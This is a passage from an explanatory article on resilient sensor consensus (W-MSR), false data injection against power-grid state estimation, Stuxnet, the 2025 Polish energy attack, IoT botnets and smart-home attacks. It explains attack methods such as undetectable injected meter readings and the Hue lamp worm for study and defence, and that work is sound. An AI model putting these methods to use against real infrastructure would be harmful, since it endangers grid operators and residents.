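A faulty value can't pull a node out of that range. Suppose a faulty value above the node's own survives the trimming. The node has then discarded $F$ other values at least as high. It has at most $F$ faulty neighbours, and one of them sent the surviving value, so at least one of the discarded values came from a working node. The faulty value is therefore no higher than a value from a working node. The same reasoning applies to values below the node's own.

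But W-MSR protects a network well only when its working sensors roughly agree. If the four working sensors had read 5, 20, 21 and 35, a false value anywhere between 5 and 35 could have influenced the result.

### Why sparse networks fail

Trimming can also prevent agreement, even when no sensor is faulty. Suppose five sensors sit along a pipeline and each receives readings only from its immediate neighbors. They read 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22. With $F = 1$, the middle sensor discards 19 and 21 and keeps its own 20. The sensors at the ends discard the only value they receive. All five sensors keep their first readings forever.

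Having many neighbours doesn't guarantee that sensors will agree, either. Suppose two rooms contain ten sensors each. Every sensor hears the nine others in its room and one in the other room, so it has ten neighbours, the number Szewczyk and colleagues assumed for their relaying network. If one room is at 20 degrees and the other at 30, each sensor discards the only value it receives from the other room, and the rooms never agree.

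LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced a different measure, network robustness. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with at least $r$ neighbours outside that group. In symbols, for all non-empty sets of nodes $S_1$ and $S_2$ with no node in common,

$$\max_{i \in S_1} |N_i \setminus S_1| \ge r \quad \text{or} \quad \max_{i \in S_2} |N_i \setminus S_2| \ge r,$$

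where $N_i$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours and $N_i \setminus S_1$ contains those outside $S_1$. W-MSR works with up to $F$ faulty neighbours per working node if the network is $(2F+1)$-robust.

The figure $2F+1$ comes from comparing two groups, the working nodes with the highest value and those with the lowest. If a node in the high group has $2F+1$ neighbours outside that group, at most $F$ of them are faulty, so at least $F+1$ are working nodes with lower values. The node discards at most $F$ low values, so at least one remains and lowers its average. If the node with enough outside neighbours is in the low group instead, at least one higher value remains and raises its average.

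The five fully connected sensors meet the condition for $F = 1$. Of any two separate groups, the smaller has at most two members, and each of them receives readings from at least three nodes outside the group. For $F = 2$ the condition requires 5-robustness, which takes at least nine fully connected nodes. The pipeline fails even for $F = 1$ because no sensor has three neighbours. The two rooms also fail because each sensor has only one neighbour outside its own room.

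The condition guarantees success, but some networks that don't meet it also work. However, *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) notes that for every $F$ above zero, W-MSR fails in some $2F$-robust network, so lowering the required robustness by one would not be safe in general. An exact condition exists if the entire network has at most $F$ faulty nodes and each sends the same value to all its neighbours. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives this condition as $(F+1, F+1)$-robustness, which requires fewer outside neighbours per node but generally more nodes that have them. A stuck sensor that broadcasts by radio fits this case because every neighbour receives the same 85.

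*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) checked the proof by computer and found imprecise wording in the main theorem and several missing steps. Its machine-checked version makes the result more reliable, but engineers still have trouble applying it. Calculating the robustness of a large network takes a prohibitive amount of computation, and they have to guess $F$ in advance. Radio links also come and go, so a network designed to meet the condition may not meet it in a given round.

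Yuan and Ishii (2022) show in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* that W-MSR needs fewer direct connections if nodes also receive values relayed from several hops away. The extra messages use energy, though. On Great Duck Island, the burrow nodes in the relaying network lasted little more than half as long as planned. The team weren't certain why, but admitted underestimating the energy nodes used to overhear their neighbours' traffic. Relaying could therefore drain the batteries sooner and produce more faulty readings.

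Another option is to give up full agreement. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* tests Friedkin–Johnsen dynamics, a rule in which each node keeps mixing its own first reading into the average. If the first reading gets half the weight in the five-sensor example, the four working nodes settle at about 31 degrees on average instead of approaching 85. That is much worse than the 20.33 from W-MSR, and the nodes end up with slightly different values. But the error stays limited in any network, and in the paper's tests this rule did better than W-MSR when connections were sparse.

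### True readings that trimming discards

Suppose instead that the fifth sensor works correctly and reads 85 because a fire has started next to it. Its message is the same as before, so the other four nodes discard it and settle on 20.33. The fifth node, following the same rule, discards the 19, averages its own 85 with 20, 20 and 21, and moves to 36.5. In the next two rounds it falls to 24.4 and then 21.3, which is close to normal room temperature.

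On Great Duck Island, Anderson wanted the unusual readings. An exceptionally warm burrow might have a petrel in it, so discarding the highest temperature could mean missing a bird. The team put cameras in some burrows to check the temperature readings against what was inside.

The redwood data contain similar cases. One sensor in the middle of the tree recorded a much wider range of temperatures than its neighbours. It hung three metres from the trunk, where the branches sheltered it less, and its readings were apparently correct. The light sensors' readings fluctuated between full sun and deep shade, each in its own pattern. Tolle and colleagues first attributed this to wind moving the branches, but then found nearly the same pattern on two successive days. Each sensor was recording the sun and shade at its own position, so a filter that removed the fluctuations as noise would have removed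 real light measurements.

Plain averaging also dilutes local events. A network that has to detect fires or occupied burrows should keep the individual readings and use consensus only for quantities common to all its nodes, such as the average temperature of a well-mixed tank.

Battery voltage can help distinguish a broken sensor from a working one in an unusual place. Tolle and colleagues removed most bad readings by discarding those taken when a node's voltage was outside set limits. They didn't compare nodes with their neighbours, so a healthy sensor in an unusual spot kept its data. A working thermometer next to a fire would presumably pass this test as long as its battery voltage stayed within the limits.

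Comparing each reading with a forecast from the same sensor's past readings is less selective. In the SensorScope data, Sharma and colleagues caught almost 97 percent of the spikes this way, but wrongly flagged 0.02 percent of all readings. About 0.01 percent of the readings were faulty, so a station with 500,000 readings would have about 50 real spikes and 100 false alarms. The test would also flag a sudden fire as a fault, at least at first.

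### When sensors fail together

The choice of $F$ assumes that few sensors fail at once. Suppose two of the five are stuck at 85, while the others read 20, 21 and 19. With $F = 1$, each working node discards only one of the two false values. After one round the three working nodes hold 42, 42 and 36.25, and their values keep rising towards 85.

Batteries installed on the same day tend to run out at about the same time, so the sensors in the Intel laboratory worked for weeks and then failed together. $F$ could have been zero for most of the deployment, but no value would have been large enough at the end. The faults affected almost a fifth of all readings. If each sensor had instead been faulty a fifth of the time, independently of the others, a node with ten neighbours would have had at most four faulty ones about 97 percent of the time, and $F = 4$ would have covered most situations in a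 robust enough network.

The Intel results of Sharma and colleagues contradict the statement in their introduction that they found no correlation between faults in different places or at different times. They had to leave one detection method out of the Intel analysis because it estimates a sensor's correct value from other sensors and assumes that their faults are unrelated. The four buoys with faulty converter boards point to another shared cause, a common hardware weakness. Heat could also cause related faults if it pushed many sensors beyond their working range on the same afternoon.

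Low batteries can also push many sensors' readings in the same direction. In the redwood, temperature readings rose as the nodes' batteries ran down, so errors from several nodes would add up instead of cancelling out. Trimming the same number of values from both ends doesn't help much when all the false ones are at the top.

Checks that use only a node's own readings can work even when its neighbours are faulty. Sharma and colleagues' forecasting method, set to predict a full day ahead, found 90 percent of the faulty Intel readings on the first day of the failures. It missed two-thirds of the faulty readings overall, presumably because after a day the forecasts relied on bad data. An operator who acted on the first day's alarms could still have replaced the batteries. Installing batteries of different ages or boards from different manufacturers should make simultaneous failures less likely,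 though it complicates maintenance.

### Are accidents ever worse than attacks?

Designers often argue that a network built to withstand attackers will also cope with accidents, which is true in a limited sense. The fifth sensor's stuck reading of 85 is one case of a Byzantine fault, because an attacker controlling that sensor could also send 85, or whichever value did the most damage. A method that tolerates $F$ members with Byzantine faults therefore also tolerates $F$ broken sensors.

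The comparison holds only for the same number of faulty nodes in the same positions. An attacker would have to work hard to take over 54 sensors one by one, but a shared battery problem disabled the sensors across the Intel laboratory within a few days. An accident can therefore do more harm than any attack the designer planned for, because W-MSR's guarantee no longer applies once the number of faulty nodes exceeds $F$.

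Accidents are probably also far more common than attacks in networks like these. Sharma and colleagues found faults in all four data sets without assuming an attacker, and there is little reason to attack a birdwatching network. Money spent on better batteries and watertight cases would probably improve the data there more than a larger $F$.

Defences against accidental faults can also use information that would be useless against an attacker. A node with a dying battery normally reports its low voltage truthfully, so the receiver can discard its temperature readings, but a hijacked node could report a healthy 2.9 volts along with a false temperature. Broken sensors agree with each other only by coincidence or through a shared cause, whereas an attacker who controls several meters in a power grid can choose false readings that are consistent with each other.

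## Falsified meter readings in power grids

Grid operators calculate the state of their network from many meter readings and reject readings that don't fit the others. An attacker can get past this check by falsifying several readings so that they all fit, but this requires access to the right meters and some knowledge of the grid.

### Estimating the state of the grid

In an alternating-current grid, the voltage rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. The timing differs slightly between substations, and engineers express each substation's timing as an angle. Power flows from the substation that is ahead to the one that is behind. In the simplified DC model, the flow along a line equals the difference between the angles at its two ends divided by the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it impedes alternating current. An operator who knows all the angles can therefore calculate the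 flow on every line and predict whether the grid would survive losing a generator.

The operator has to infer the angles from the meters. If $x$ is the list of unknown angles and $z$ the list of readings, the model is

$$z = Hx + e,$$

where $e$ contains the random errors of the meters. The matrix $H$ states how each reading depends on each angle. It follows from the map of the lines and their reactances.

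Take three substations, each with a line to the other two. One serves as the reference and has an angle of zero, and the others have angles $x_1$ and $x_2$. If every reactance is 1, the meters on the three lines read $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, so

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With true values of 10 and 4, perfect meters read 10, 4 and 6. Two of these readings are enough to calculate both angles. The third is redundant, so the operator can use it to check the others.

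Real meters are slightly inaccurate, so usually no pair of angles fits all three readings exactly. Least-squares estimation chooses the angles whose predicted readings come closest, by minimising the sum of the squared differences. The solution is

$$\hat{x} = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W z,$$

where $W$ gives more weight to more accurate meters.

### The residual test

The residual, $z - H\hat{x}$, is the difference between the meter readings and the readings predicted by the fit. Suppose an attacker changes the first reading to 12. The best fit to 12, 4 and 6 is $\hat{x}_1 = 11.33$ and $\hat{x}_2 = 4.67$, which predicts readings of 11.33, 4.67 and 6.67. Each prediction is off by 0.67, and the squares of the three errors add up to about 1.33.

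The false reading sets off an alarm only if the residual is large compared with the meters' normal errors. The operator divides the squared residual by the variance of those errors and compares the result with a limit from the chi-squared distribution, which describes how large the result would be by chance. With three meters and two unknowns, a limit of 3.84 produces false alarms 5 percent of the time. If the meters' standard error is 0.5, the result is 1.33 / 0.25 = 5.33, which sets off the alarm, but if the standard error is 1, the result is only 1.33 and the false reading passes.

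After an alarm, the operator has to find the bad reading. A common method removes the reading with the largest residual, relative to its normal error, and repeats the calculation. In this example all three residuals are the same size, so the operator knows that something is wrong but not which meter to distrust. Additional redundant meters would help. Other methods can handle several bad readings that mask one another, but they start only after the residual test raises an alarm.

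### False readings that fit

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can avoid the alarm altogether. The attacker chooses an error $c$ for the estimated angles and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. Two lines of algebra show why the test fails:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{bad}} = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W (z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c,$$

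$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The estimate moves by $c$ but the residual stays the same, so the false readings pass the test whenever the genuine ones would have, however large $c$ is.

In the example, an attacker who wants to raise $x_1$ by 2 chooses $c = (2, 0)$, which gives $a = (2, 0, 2)$. The first reading becomes 12 and the third becomes 8.

| Readings | Estimated angles | Squared residual |
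|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 6 (genuine) | 10 and 4 | 0 |
| 12, 4, 6 | 11.33 and 4.67 | 1.33 |
| 12, 4, 8 | 12 and 4 | 0 |
| 12, 6, 6 | 12 and 6 | 0 |

Changing two readings is therefore safer for the attacker than changing one, and it moves the estimate by the full amount. The operator believes that two lines carry more power than they do and may reduce generation unnecessarily. If the attacker reversed the signs, the same method could hide a real overload.

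### How many meters the attacker needs

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on five IEEE test systems, standard model grids that engineers use to compare methods. Each system is named after its number of buses, the points where lines meet. The simulated meters measured the power entering or leaving the grid at each bus and the flow at both ends of each line.

| Test grid | Meters | Unknown angles | Smallest number of meters found for an attack | Number of meters that always suffices |
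|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 27 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| 14 buses | 54 | 13 | 4 | 42 |
| 30 buses | 112 | 29 | 4 | 84 |
| 118 buses | 490 | 117 | 4 | 374 |
| 300 buses | 1,122 | 299 | 4 | 824 |

The number in the fourth column is small because each angle affects only a few nearby meters. For a bus at the end of a single line, one would expect four: the meter at the bus, the meter at its only neighbour, and one at each end of the line. Such an attack misleads the operator about one small part of the grid, and the attacker has little choice about which part.

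The last column is $m - n + 1$ for $m$ meters and $n$ unknown angles. An attack is always possible with any set of that many meters. An attacker who picks meters at random usually needs fewer, but far more than four. A random 30 percent of the meters allowed an undetectable attack about 60 percent of the time in the 300-bus grid and 10 percent in the 118-bus grid.

Attacks on chosen targets are harder. Changing one particular angle without disturbing the rest required falsifying at most 10 meters in most cases, but nearly 40 for some buses in the 300-bus grid. Changing ten chosen angles at once required between 55 and 140 of the 1,122 meters. The false values in these tests were 100 times larger than the real ones, so even a crude check against physical limits would catch them. Smaller false values require the same meters, however, so this doesn't weaken the result much.

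### When the attacker can reach only some meters

An attacker may not be able to choose the best meters, since some are in locked or guarded buildings. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker control of 350 randomly selected meters out of the 490 in the 118-bus grid. The attacker could still change only 8 to 11 of the 117 angles individually without affecting the others. Limited access is therefore a serious obstacle to a precise attack, but less of one to an attack that may distort any part of the estimate.

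Meter readings pass through shared equipment on their way to the control centre, so an attacker who takes over a device that collects them from a whole area can change many at once without visiting each meter. *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (2015) found that an attack confined to part of a network can lead to overloaded lines.

The operator can use the same mathematics to choose which meters to protect. If only the third meter in the example is secure, the attacker can still change the first two readings to 12 and 6, which agree with the genuine 6 on the third. Once two of the three meters are secure, their readings determine both angles, so any change to the remaining reading produces a residual. In general, the secure meters' readings must be enough to calculate every angle. This takes at least as many secure meters as there are unknown angles,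 or 299 of the 1,122 in the 300-bus grid. The operator has to choose them carefully, since 299 meters clustered in one region would leave other regions open to attack.

Protecting about a quarter of the meters is harder than it sounds, because the protection has to cover the whole path from the sensor to the estimation program. Authentication alone can't do this, since a hijacked meter would still sign its false readings.

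### What the attacker must know about the grid

To calculate $Hc$, the attacker needs the relevant parts of $H$. Power companies usually keep this information secret, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to get. But they note that a commercial mapping system contained every major substation and high-voltage line in North America, and that an attacker could learn more from satellite photos or by deceiving employees.

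Approximate knowledge of the grid may be enough for a small attack, but it limits how far the attacker can move the estimate. If a wrong reactance leads the attacker in the example to add 2 to the first reading but only 1.6 to the third, the squared residual is 0.05 instead of 1.33. The squared residual grows with the square of the attack's size, so adding 20 and 16 raises it to 5.33, which would set off the alarm even with meters whose standard error is 1.

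Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold*, worked out the minimum an attacker has to know in order to find every undetectable attack. In the triangle of lines, the three readings fit together whenever

$$z_1 - z_2 - z_3 = 0.$$

This condition follows because the angle differences around a closed loop sum to zero. Li and colleagues proved that in the DC model, with a flow meter on each line, the residual test checks only one such condition for each independent loop in the grid. An attacker therefore needs to know only which lines form the loops and how their reactances compare, not the exact reactances or anything about lines that belong to no loop. The test can't check the meter on a line outside every loop, so a false reading there always passes unless other meters, such as those at the buses, cover the same power.

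Attackers without a map of the grid might learn these relationships from past readings. Li and colleagues consider this the most realistic form of the attack and give a workable method for the DC model. The full AC model, which includes voltages and is not linear, is much harder. They say that finding the loops from AC readings alone is almost impossible because there are too many combinations to search. An attacker who also has a map of the lines could do it.

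*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) is less reassuring about the AC model. It describes the residual as the distance between the readings received and the nearest set of readings that a real grid could produce. If an attacker replaces one physically possible set with another, this distance stays small, even in the AC model. Xiao and Weng trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, on past readings. They built in the general form of the AC equations but not the details of the particular grid. The autoencoder generated false readings that could get past the residual test in simulated grids of 14 to 200 buses.

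Xiao and Weng also co-wrote the first paper, and the two results are compatible. Finding every undetectable attack may be almost impossible, but an attacker needs only one. The attacker also needs plenty of past readings, which Xiao and Weng think could leak from the outside companies that increasingly process such data. Because operators switch lines on and off, a pattern learned from those readings may no longer fit the grid.

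### Detection methods in 2026

Several recent methods look for mistakes that an attacker with incomplete knowledge is likely to make. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) adds the loop conditions to a detector that learns from data. In simulations of grids with 14 to 118 buses, this separated normal from falsified readings better than learning from data alone. But a forgery of the form $Hc$ satisfies every loop condition, so checking those conditions can't reveal it.

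*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) looks for forged readings that contain too little random error. A neural network that generates a complete set of readings tends to smooth out the random errors found in genuine ones. With a standard error of 0.5, the three meters in the example should produce an average squared residual of 0.25. If the squared residual stays close to zero for an hour, something is probably wrong. But an attacker who adds $Hc$ to genuine readings leaves their random errors in place, and one who uses a neural network could presumably add artificial noise.

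Small attacks are hard to detect for a different reason: they can look like ordinary meter errors. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) focuses on these attacks.

Xiao and Weng conclude that operators need to do more than check whether readings are consistent with each other. Operators could compare each estimate with earlier ones, because a sudden shift of several angles would be suspicious even if all the readings agreed. However, an attacker could avoid a sudden shift by introducing the error gradually, as with GPS spoofing. Secure meters at well-chosen points seem more dependable, because the attacker can't alter their readings. Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated grids, so it is hard to estimate how many false alarms the newer detectors would cause in a real control room.

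### Stuxnet's replayed readings

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of false readings in an industrial plant, though it involved no state estimation. It attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, which used thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges that break easily if the gas pressure or speed is wrong. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses two versions of the attack, which misled the operators in different ways.

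The earlier version raised the pressure. It first recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then played them back in a loop while it closed valves that would have let gas escape. The recording went to the control room's displays and to any alarm program that relied on the same data. The controller's normal software also received the recording and kept running, but its commands no longer had any effect. Langner believes the attackers also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that separate pressure controllers would treat a dangerous pressure as normal.

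The later version changed the centrifuges' speed from the usual 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes, and in another attack to 120. Langner found that it suspended the controller's normal software and did not replay recorded readings, though many accounts say it did. Since nothing updated the speed stored in the controller's memory, any display that used it would have kept showing the last normal value. The speed hardly varies in normal operation, so an unchanging number would not have looked odd.

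An attacker who replays genuine readings doesn't have to calculate anything like $Hc$, because readings taken from the plant at the same time already fit together. A time stamp wouldn't have helped detect Stuxnet's replay, since Stuxnet replaced the values inside the controller before the controller passed them on.

Replaying old readings in the same way would be harder in a power grid, where consumption changes throughout the day and the meters are spread over many substations. An old reading from one meter would soon conflict with current readings from its neighbours and produce a residual. The attacker would have to replay the readings of a whole area, and these would still have to match the flows on the lines leading out of it.

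### The attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during a period of cold and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. Their purpose was purely destructive, according to the January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national incident response team. The attackers damaged the controllers that send readings from the farms' substations to the grid operator and carry out its commands. They overwrote the software on some controllers and deleted the files on others.

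When the controllers stopped communicating, the operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms continued to produce electricity. CERT Polska classified the effects as "loss of view" and "loss of control", using MITRE's catalogue of attacks on industrial systems. It didn't list the catalogue's separate category for manipulated readings. Dragos, a security company that took part in the response, also reported loss of view and loss of control, but no power outages.

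The attackers also tried to destroy data at a large heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers, but security software blocked them. They did more damage at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, they reached this plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with its equipment. They stopped the plant's controllers and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down, but customers didn't lose heat or electricity.

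CERT Polska reports no falsified readings at this plant either. The evidence is incomplete because staff had to reset the controllers to restart the plant, which erased the controllers' logs. But a stopped turbine is easy to notice, and attackers trying to deceive the operators would be unlikely to have locked them out as well.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure largely matched that of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. Dragos attributes the attack, with moderate confidence, to a group it calls ELECTRUM, which it also blames for the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid.

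The attackers could probably, in principle, have sent false readings instead, because they had enough access to replace the software on many of the controllers. That would have required working software that produced believable values, whereas breaking a controller takes only a corrupted file. To pass a residual test, the false values would also have had to match the readings from the grid operator's own meters nearby. Polish grid operators require the farms to communicate through simple serial links, which make it harder to break into the operator's network from a substation but would carry a false reading just as they carry a genuine one.

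Losing a meter's readings can also make a later deception easier. If the third meter in the example stops reporting, the operator can still calculate both angles from the other two, but has no redundant reading to check them against. If an attacker then changes the first reading to 12, the residual is zero. There is no sign that anyone attempted this in Poland. CERT Polska estimates that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid.

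### Has anyone deceived a grid's state estimator?

No coordinated false-data attack on a power grid's state estimator has been publicly documented. Xiao and Weng cite the malicious programs Stuxnet and Triton as evidence that attacks on industrial systems are feasible, but neither targeted a state estimator.

A successful attack would raise no alarm, so one could have happened unnoticed. Any physical damage would probably prompt an investigation, though investigators might look for an ordinary cause first. Staff at the smaller Polish plant initially blamed a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance there at the time. They reported the shutdown only for information, and CERT Polska recognised a possible attack because it knew of the other incidents that day.

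A more likely explanation for the lack of cases is that attackers have easier options. To falsify the estimate, they must know the grid and control several matching meters, and the attack does harm only if an operator reacts badly to the false picture. Anyone with that much access can often stop the equipment directly, as the attackers did in Poland. They got into many of the controllers with the manufacturers' default logins, a weakness also common in household devices.

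## Hijacked IoT devices in homes and buildings

Attackers got into many of the Polish controllers through default logins, which are also a common way into the cameras, routers and television boxes in people's homes. An attacker who takes over such a device can use it to send traffic to targets elsewhere on the internet, infect other devices, or send them false messages. Sending traffic doesn't require other devices to trust the hijacked one. Infecting them often does, because a lamp, for example, may accept a software update from a nearby lamp. False messages mislead other devices only if those devices trust the sender.

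### Why the devices are easy to take over

Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Physical Event Verification in Smart Homes*, blame insecure devices on manufacturers' short development cycles, which favour new features and an early launch over security. Many vulnerable devices also don't get the updates that would fix them. Owners have little reason to replace a router that still works, even if the manufacturer stopped supporting it years ago.

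Old flaws therefore remain useful to people who build botnets, which are groups of hijacked devices controlled by one operator. According to ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026), which reproduces a report by the security company Fortinet, a botnet called Evooo1Bot has been attacking devices since July 2026 through ten known flaws dating from 2007 to 2025. Most affect routers, but one affects an office telephone system and another a remote control unit for industrial equipment. Attempted attacks don't show how many devices still have the 2007 flaw, but the operators would have little reason to include it if it never worked. The malware also guesses passwords automatically. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the malware turns devices into proxies, which relay other people's traffic and hide where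 it came from.

Owners can do even less about shared keys. A manufacturer that stores the same secret key in every unit of a model avoids managing millions of keys, but takes the same risk as an operator whose drones all share a key.

### Botnets from Mirai to Kimwolf

The Mirai botnet made hijacked household devices widely known in late 2016. Its operators used them for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which so many devices send traffic to one server that it can no longer answer its real users. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* lists home routers, air-quality monitors and surveillance cameras among the devices. One victim, the hosting company OVH, reported more than one terabit of traffic per second.

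Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, followed Mirai for seven months and measured a peak of 600,000 infected devices. According to eSecurity Planet's article on the study, *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, peaked at the end of November 2016 and had shrunk to about 100,000 devices by the end of February 2017.

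The largest recent botnets are several times bigger. In March 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted the servers behind four of them, called Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets Behind Record 31.4 Tbps Global DDoS* (2026), the four botnets had infected at least three million devices, including video recorders, webcams and Wi-Fi routers. In November 2025, a 35-second attack from Aisuru and Kimwolf reached 31.4 terabits per second, about thirty times the traffic that OVH had reported.

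| Botnet | Date | Estimated devices | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | November 2016 | 600,000 | Antonakakis and colleagues |
| Aisuru | September 2025 | Nearly 200,000 active per day | The network operator Lumen |
| Kimwolf | October 2025 | About 800,000 | Lumen |
| Kimwolf | March 2026 | More than 2 million | The Hacker News |
| All four botnets in the US case | March 2026 | At least 3 million | The Hacker News |
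| An unnamed botnet | Early 2026 | 13.5 million | The security company Qrator Labs |

These numbers are hard to compare because some count the devices active on one day and others count every infected device. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) puts Aisuru and Kimwolf together at between one and four million devices. The largest figure, reported in TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks*, comes from a company that sells protection against DDoS attacks, and the article doesn't specify what kinds of device the botnet contains.

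Shutting down a botnet's servers does not repair the hijacked devices. Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* describes how, over four months, Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 servers that controlled the two botnets. Each time, the operators had new servers running within hours.

Kimwolf exploited trust between devices in order to grow, although a flood of traffic needs no such trust, since a public website has to accept traffic from strangers. Older botnets searched the open internet for vulnerable devices, so a device behind a home router was fairly safe. Kimwolf got in through residential proxy services, which route their customers' traffic through private internet connections. Once it controlled a television box inside a home, it could reach other devices on the same network that the router shielded from outside, and many household devices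 are safe only if everything else on their network is harmless.

### A worm that jumps from lamp to lamp

Infection can also spread without the internet. *IoT Goes Nuclear*, by Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues, describes how a worm, a program that copies itself from device to device, could spread among Philips Hue smart lamps. The lamps communicate over ZigBee, a low-power radio standard, and each can send and receive. An infected lamp can therefore reach a lamp in the flat next door, even if the two households use separate networks with different keys.

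The first of the two protections the worm has to get past is a distance check. A lamp joins a new network only if the request arrives with a strong signal, which normally means that the sender is within about a metre. All certified products of this type, from every manufacturer, use the same master key for joining, and that key leaked in 2015, so the distance check was the main barrier left. But a bug in the chip maker's code let a certain kind of invalid request bypass the check. The researchers installed five lamps on the third floor of an office building and launched a drone 350 metres away, carrying a cheap standard transmitter. The lamps began to leave their network soon after take-off, and they blinked SOS in Morse code while the drone hovered outside.

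The second protection covers software updates. A lamp installs an update only if it has been encrypted and authenticated with the right key, but all lamps of the same model shared one key. The researchers recovered it by measuring tiny changes in a lamp's power consumption while it checked an update, using equipment that cost a few hundred dollars. They then loaded software in which they had changed only the version name. An attacker can buy a lamp in a shop but has to capture a drone to get its shared key.

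Whether such a worm dies out or crosses a city depends on how densely the lamps are spread. Suppose $N$ lamps are scattered at random over an area $A$, and a lamp can infect any other within a distance $D$. Draw a disc of radius $D/2$ around each lamp. Two discs overlap exactly when their lamps are close enough to infect each other, so a chain of overlapping discs is a path for the worm. With few lamps, the discs form small, separate clusters. Once their combined area reaches about 1.128 times the area of the city, most of them suddenly join into one cluster. This gives a critical number of

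$$N = \frac{1.128\,A}{\pi (D/2)^2}.$$

At that density, each lamp has on average about 4.5 others within range. For Paris, which covers 105 square kilometres, the formula gives about 15,000 lamps when $D$ is 100 metres. Ronen and colleagues thought Paris had almost certainly passed this number.

That conclusion depends heavily on the range. Philips engineers told the researchers that the range can be less than 30 metres in a dense city, which would raise the critical number to about 168,000. Households also often have several lamps, and five in one flat reach hardly further than one, so the real number would be higher still. The researchers had no count of the lamps in Paris. They supposed that smart lighting might make up 5 percent of Philips' consumer lighting sales in 2015, or about 26 million euros. At 25 euros each, that would be about a million lamps sold worldwide that year. A worm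 that spread through an office block or a dense neighbourhood seems much more plausible than one that covered the whole city.

Such a worm could still have done lasting damage by blocking all later updates. Nobody can reprogram these lamps without taking them apart, so the owners would have had to throw them away. The worm would have spread to any lamp within radio range, even if the networks of different buildings had been separated, which is a common response to an attack. The researchers tested the takeover and the false update separately and never combined them into a working worm, because they feared it might escape.

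Ronen and colleagues reported the flaws in July 2016, and in October Philips released an update that reduced the takeover range to a metre or less. With $D$ at one metre, the critical number for Paris is about 150 million lamps, so the update effectively ended the danger of a citywide worm by this route. They list the takeover flaw as fixed but don't report that Philips replaced the shared update key. They recommend giving each lamp its own key or using public-key signatures. With public-key signatures, a lamp stores only the key for checking updates, so an attacker who takes one apart can't sign an update for the others.

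### How a false event sets off other devices

A hijacked device can also mislead its neighbours without altering their software. In most smart homes, devices report events such as "door opened" to a hub, a central controller that carries out the owner's rules. One rule might turn on the kitchen light when the kitchen door opens. The hub can't detect the door's position directly, so it acts on the door sensor's message.

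Birnbach and colleagues describe a home where opening the front door makes the hub switch the house to "home mode", which unlocks the back door. An attacker who controls the front-door sensor can falsely report that the door has opened, then walk in through the back. Authentication doesn't help, because the false report comes from the real sensor. An attacker can also exploit a device that seems unrelated to security. In another example, the back door unlocks when someone turns on the kitchen light.

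An attacker may be able to mislead a home's devices without hijacking any of them. *Towards Practical Integrity in the Smart Home with HomeEndorser* (2021) describes a house where a security camera switches on when the owner leaves and off when she returns. A burglar breaks into an online service that controls one of her smart switches and also has permission to change the house's status. He sets the status to "home", which switches off the camera even though he has no access to it. A false "nobody home" would switch this camera on, but in a house where the heating or lights depend on the same status, it could leave a resident cold or in the dark.

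Blocking a true message can be as dangerous as sending a false one. *Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification*, by Ozmen, Song and colleagues, mentions a house that unlocks its door when the fire alarm sounds. If an attacker blocks the alarm's message, the door stays locked during a fire.

### Peeves: checking events against their physical traces

A real event usually leaves traces that other sensors can detect. When a door closes, it makes a noise, shakes the wall and changes the light and air pressure in the room. Birnbach and colleagues built a system called Peeves that checks for these traces whenever a device reports an event. They tested it for two weeks in an office where four people worked, using 48 sensors and 22 types of event involving a door, a window, a fridge, a radiator and other equipment.

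Peeves learns from past events which sensors are useful. For each measurement $F$ and event $E$, it calculates

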